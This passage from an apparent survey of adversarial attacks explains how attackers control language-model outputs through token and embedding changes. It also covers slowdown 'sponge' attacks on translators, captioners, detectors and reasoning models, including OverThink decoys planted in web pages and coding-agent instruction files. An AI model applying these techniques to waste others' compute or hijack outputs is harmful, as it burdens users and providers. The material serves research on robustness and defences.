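A language model allows a better-controlled comparison, because the same model can act as a classifier or as a sequence model. It is a classifier with one label per token in its vocabulary if the attacker specifies only the next token, and it has a structured output if the attacker specifies the next four.

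*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) makes this comparison on Pythia-70M, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The input was 40 random tokens, and the target was a random string of one, two or four tokens. The attack tried every vocabulary token at each input position in turn, starting from the first, and kept the best. The table shows how many input tokens it had to replace to succeed half the time.

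| Output tokens specified | Input tokens replaced | Replaced per output token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 8.4 |

When the attacker specifies four output tokens instead of one, the number of possible outputs grows by a factor of about 10¹⁴, but the attacker has to replace only 2.9 times as many input tokens. The difficulty of forcing an exact output therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length. This agrees with the results for captions and speech, but here the input is discrete as well.

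Fort then attacked the same model through continuous input. The attack added an optimised vector to the embeddings of the first few tokens and left the rest of the input alone. The number of output tokens it could control grew in proportion to the number of embeddings it changed:

t_max = κ · a

where a is the number of embeddings changed and t_max is the target length at which half the attacks succeed. For Pythia-70M, κ was 24.2, so changing a single embedding controlled about 24 output tokens. Replacing a single token controlled only 0.12. Moving from discrete to continuous input therefore increased the attacker's control about 200 times, far more than the difference between specifying one output token and four.

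This comparison does not measure robustness to small changes. Fort put no limit on the size of the added vectors, and the token attack replaced most of the input when the target had four tokens. The search also passed through the input only once, so a better search might replace fewer tokens.

### Control per input dimension

Fort explains the gap by counting bits. An embedding in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,304 tokens is worth only 15.6 bits. If d is the number of values in an embedding, p the bits per value and V the vocabulary size, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit is

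χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

This ratio is 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6), or 21.7, for the continuous attack and 8.3 for the token attack, so each bit is more useful to the attacker when it selects a real token. Discrete input seems to protect the model because it gives the attacker so few bits.

This supports a limited version of the claim that structured outputs are harder to attack. Attackers cannot dictate an output with more information than the part of the input they control can convey. At Fort's measured rate, replacing all 40 input tokens would let an attacker control only about five output tokens. With continuous input, attackers are usually far from this limit. DeepSpeech, for example, receives hundreds of input values for every character it can output.

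In Fort's paper, χ ranges from 15 to 25 across the five Pythia models but is 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1, although Fort describes it as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. Later work found larger differences. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised a single input vector to make a model generate a chosen text with at least 99% of its tokens correct. The table compares their results for random words with Fort's for random tokens.

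| Model | Values in one vector | Tokens controlled, Fort | Tokens controlled, Kuratov and colleagues | Values per token, Kuratov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 11.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | not tested | 316 | 6.5 |

The two studies agree closely on the larger Pythia models, although they define success differently. An attacker can control more than twice as many tokens with Llama-3.2-1B as with Pythia-1.4B, even though the two models' input vectors are the same size. The number of input dimensions alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the output an attacker can control. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of their input vectors because of better training and design.

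Control also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors, compared with 512 tokens of ordinary book text with one.

The predictability of the target matters more than its length. A single vector could make Llama-3.2-1B produce 512 tokens from a book but only 316 tokens of random words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by nearly the same amount in both cases. An attacker can therefore get predictable words with almost no extra effort, much as a language model in the decoder helped attacks on speech recognisers.

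Word-by-word decoding seems to help the attacker too. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, made models output an entire text in a single pass, so no token could depend on earlier ones. They used two optimised vectors, one at the start and the other repeated at every later position. Llama-3.1-8B still produced up to 724 chosen tokens. For natural text, word-by-word decoding typically let them control about twice as much information, but for random words the two methods performed similarly.

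Attackers can't usually insert vectors into a model that accepts only text. Fort points out that they may be able to do so indirectly if a model also accepts images, because the model converts images into vectors and places them among the word embeddings. The attacks on LLaVA used this route, making small changes to an image that caused the model to produce exact sentences.

Kuratov and colleagues, as well as Mezentsev and Oseledets, let the vectors take any value, as Fort did, so their results show how much an attacker could control without a perturbation budget. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko (2026) tied one of the two vectors used for single-pass generation to a separate representation of the text's meaning. The model then reproduced the text much less accurately, which suggests that an attacker restricted to small changes would also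 control fewer tokens.

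## Output length and running time: failures a classifier does not have

All the attacks described so far are meant to make a model's output wrong. An attacker may instead want to slow the model down or make it use more computation, to drain a phone's battery, delay a car's object detector or run up a company's computing bill. Many structured models are vulnerable to this in a way that ordinary classifiers are not.

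### Where the extra work comes from

An image classifier passes every image through the same layers. Changing the pixels changes the numbers it multiplies but not how many multiplications it does, so two images of the same size take about the same time to process. The same is true of most segmentation networks, because the number of labels they output depends only on the size of the image.

A model that generates text one token at a time runs its decoder once per token, so a text twice as long takes roughly twice the work. It stops when it produces an end symbol or reaches the developer's limit. In most object detectors, the network does a fixed amount of work, but non-maximum suppression takes longer when it receives more boxes. The weakness therefore comes from the variable length of the text or list of boxes, not from having many linked outputs.

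Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, ran the same attack on text classifiers and translators. They started with random strings, then repeatedly selected those that took the most energy to process and combined and altered them. Because the attack doesn't start from real sentences, it shows how much energy an input of a given length can take to process, not what a small perturbation can do. The table compares 15-character attack strings with ordinary text of the same length.

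| Task | Output | GPU time | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence acceptable? | Label | 0.92× | 1.11× |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | Label | 0.95× | 1.12× |
| WSC: does a pronoun refer to a given noun? | Label | 5.51× | 8.89× |
| English to French | Text | 3.89× | 4.32× |
| English to German (2018 model) | Text | 26.49× | 30.81× |
| English to Russian | Text | 22.85× | 26.43× |

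Two of the classifiers hardly slowed down, while two of the translators took more than 20 times as long. The model for WSC is a clear exception. It writes no text but still slowed down, so the extra work must come from how it processes the input.

An attacker can increase that work by using strings that split into more tokens. The word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but with a single typing error it becomes seven. The work a text classifier does therefore depends on the number of tokens in its input, not the number of characters.

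Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's online translator without knowing its design. With 50-character inputs, they raised its response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

### A gradient for length

Output length is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient, just as word error rate has none. But the probability of the end symbol changes smoothly, so the attacker can use its gradient instead.

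Let eᵢ be the probability that the model ends its text at step i. If the model picks its words at random from its predictions, the probability that it is still writing after n steps is

(1 − e₁) · (1 − e₂) · … · (1 − eₙ)

If the end symbol has probability e = 0.1 at every step, the average output has ten tokens, counting the end symbol. Lowering e to 0.02 raises the average to 50. The attacker can therefore minimise a simple surrogate loss, the average of the eᵢ over the current output.

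A greedy decoder stops at the first step where the end symbol scores highest. Suppose a captioner writes "a dog runs" and then gives the end symbol a probability of 0.91. To lengthen the caption, the attacker has to lower that probability until a word such as "on" scores higher. Each step added after that has its own end-symbol probability. The first gradient did not cover these steps, so the attacker recomputes it as the caption grows.

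It is hard to delay the end symbol while the earlier words stay the same, because a complete sentence is a natural place to stop. Attackers therefore usually add a second loss term that makes the model's current choice of words less likely.

### Captioners and vision-language models

Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, used both terms against four captioners. (They are not the Chen and colleagues behind ShapeShifter or Show-and-Fool.) The longest caption in the training data had 53 words, so they capped captions at 60. With an L2 budget, the attack increased the number of decoder steps by 409% to 484%, making captions five to six times as long. Running time on a graphics card rose by only 193% to 297%, probably because the image encoder runs once regardless of caption length.

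For one captioner, the increase was exactly 483.86% for all three values of a weight in the loss. This suggests that nearly every caption had reached the length limit and that a higher limit would have allowed a larger slowdown.

Attacks designed to cause errors slow the model down much less than the slowdown attack does. PGD with an L2 budget increased the number of steps by 19% to 87%. The slowdown attack, however, also caused errors, cutting the captions' BLEU scores by more than 90%.

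Larger vision-language models usually pick words at random, so the same image can produce different texts. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed for this case. Its loss has three parts, which lower the average probability of the end symbol, make the model less certain of every token, and make its internal representations of the tokens more varied. The attack used 1,000 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens. The table shows average output lengths on 1,000 COCO photographs.

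| Model | No attack | NICGSlowDown | Verbose Images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 179.4 | 318.7 | 32× |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 103.5 | 226.7 | 26× |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 93.7 | 140.4 | 2.2× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 232.8 | 321.4 | 7.1× |

Gao and colleagues report an overall increase of 7.87 times, but the increase varied widely between models. The two models that normally write short captions had outputs that could lengthen the most. Random noise had almost no effect on any of the models.

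Running time and energy use rose nearly in proportion to output length. BLIP-2 took 7.97 seconds per image instead of 0.39 and used 322 joules instead of 16. Each extra token added about 35 milliseconds and 1.4 joules.

On BLIP-2, the attack's uncertainty loss alone produced 140 tokens, more than the 119 produced by its end-symbol loss alone. This may be because spreading the probability evenly over a large vocabulary leaves very little for the end symbol.

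### Translators

The NICGSlowDown team also attacked three translation models in *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022). They used the gradient of the end symbol's probability to find the most influential token in a sentence, then tried many small changes to that token and kept the one that gave the longest translation. This last step needs no surrogate, because the attacker can measure the length of each output.

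In one example, inserting the letter "b" into a German word raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. The most effective type of one-token edit increased processor time by an average of 86% for a translator from AllenAI, 352% for Google's T5 and 3,154% for one from Helsinki-NLP. The Helsinki translator had a limit of 512 tokens and the other two had a limit of 200, which may explain part of the difference.

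Seq2Sick, an attack meant to cause wrong translations, increased decoder steps by at most 12% on the same systems. But discrete input gave the Helsinki translator little protection against an attack designed to lengthen the output.

### Detectors

YOLO normally discards almost all of its candidate boxes for low confidence, so few reach non-maximum suppression. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) attacks this step with a loss that raises the confidence of rejected boxes to the threshold, shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less, and preserves the detections of real objects. Reducing overlap slows suppression, which runs fastest when one box eliminates many others.

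If no box eliminates another, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. The paper's description of the filter implies this quadratic growth, although the paper calls it factorial. The measured times rose much less steeply, presumably because the hardware makes many comparisons at once.

Shapira and colleagues optimised a single perturbation to work on any image from a driving dataset. Normally, about 80 boxes reached the filter, which took 2.2 milliseconds to run. A moderate version of the attack raised this to 9,000 boxes and 13 milliseconds, and the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. A version that was not designed to preserve these detections reached 19,200 boxes and 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects.

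On video, the stronger version raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The filter accounted for all the increase, since the rest of the process took 21.7 milliseconds in both cases. Detection transformers such as DETR do not use this filter, so this attack should not slow them down.

The perturbation that Shapira and colleagues optimised on YOLOv5 alone had no effect on the speed of YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. When they optimised a perturbation on all three models at once, it slowed all three.

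### Models that write out long reasoning

Since late 2024, many language models have written out long reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this text but charge for it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed a decoy problem in a web page or other material that such a model reads while answering a question. The model works on the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual.

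For most models, the decoy added 300 to 400 tokens to the input, so it is not a small perturbation in the sense used for images. The attack also works without gradients. Kumar and colleagues ask a language model for variations on a decoy and keep those that cause the most reasoning. They argue that gradient methods need a particular target text, which a slowdown attack does not have. They do cite a white-box attack that made reasoning up to nine times longer, but it has to compute gradients over very long outputs.

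The table shows results from a simpler version of the attack, without this optimisation, on two sets of factual questions.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, FreshQA | Accuracy, FreshQA | Reasoning tokens, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 |
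| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 |

For o1, this is a 13-fold increase on FreshQA and a 46-fold increase on SQuAD. The total under attack is almost the same on both datasets. The ratios differ because SQuAD questions normally need less reasoning. Accuracy hardly changes, so a test that checks only the answers would not detect the attack.

Newer models are not more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Some of this increase may be because Claude Fable 5 tends to reason at greater length anyway.

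The decoys also transferred well between models. Those optimised on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 reason 12 times as long, slightly more than the 10.5 times from decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. In coding agents, decoys hidden in instruction files increased reasoning by 2.8 times for Claude Code, 4.3 times for Codex and 12.7 times for OpenCode, and all the resulting programs still passed their tests.

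Robots that use vision-language models can read such text from their surroundings. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found that text in a scene reliably slows the model down when it seems to demand more reasoning, but arbitrary text does not. The first 32 tokens of the output often indicate whether it will be long, so an attacker can use them as another proxy for length, which takes much less computation than generating the complete output.

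### What defences cost

The obvious defence is to limit output length. Most translators already do, but the limit is usually very high. Chen and colleagues found 1,400 public translation systems with a stated limit, and 1,370 of them allowed 500 to 600 tokens. They argue that a low limit is impractical, because a limit of 42 would cut off at least half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations in a collection of United Nations documents. But the longest text they list for that language pair has a length of 180. A limit of 250 would have fit every text they list for that pair and still halved the attacker's maximum, although a system that splits words into many tokens would need a higher limit. They instead propose checking inputs with a separate detector before translating them.

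Shapira and colleagues point out that a time limit on a car's object detector could interrupt it every few frames, which is itself a failure, and that limiting the number of boxes may remove real objects. Keeping only the highest-scoring boxes might work against their attack, which raises the scores of phantom boxes only to the confidence threshold. An attacker who knew about this defence could change the loss to raise the scores further.

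Defences for reasoning models can make the answers worse. Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial and open-source tools for detecting malicious instructions, and none flagged the decoys. They then used another language model to remove irrelevant text before the reasoning model read it. Against decoys written to fit the surrounding text, this returned reasoning to its normal length but lowered accuracy from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). Rewording the text lowered accuracy to 40% and still left reasoning 1.5 times as long as normal. These accuracy figures are rough, since a model under attack with no defence scored 100% on the same test.

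A developer can also limit how much the model reasons. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing this limit on the user's question alone, because an attacker could alter the other material to make the task look harder. Any such limit may also cut short the reasoning on a legitimately hard question.

### Classifiers that can be slowed down

Some classifiers also use more computation on some inputs than on others. A multi-exit network can return a label after only a few layers if an early prediction is confident enough, and it passes harder images on to later layers. Shapira and colleagues cite 2020 work by Hong and colleagues that slowed such networks with adversarial examples. An attacker only has to keep the early predictions uncertain. Networks that skip layers or calculations on easy inputs have a similar weakness.

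Even a classifier with a fixed number of layers may use more energy on some images than others if its hardware skips multiplications by zero. Shumailov and colleagues exploited this by increasing the number of non-zero values inside image models, but the effect was much weaker than on translation models. When Shapira and colleagues tried the same method on YOLO's network, it failed because most of the values were already non-zero.

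A multi-exit classifier can never do more work than one complete pass through its layers. If it has 50 layers that take equal time and an image normally exits after 10, an attack can make it take at most five times as long. But if a captioner normally writes nine tokens and has a limit of 512, an attack can make it run more than 50 times as many decoder steps.
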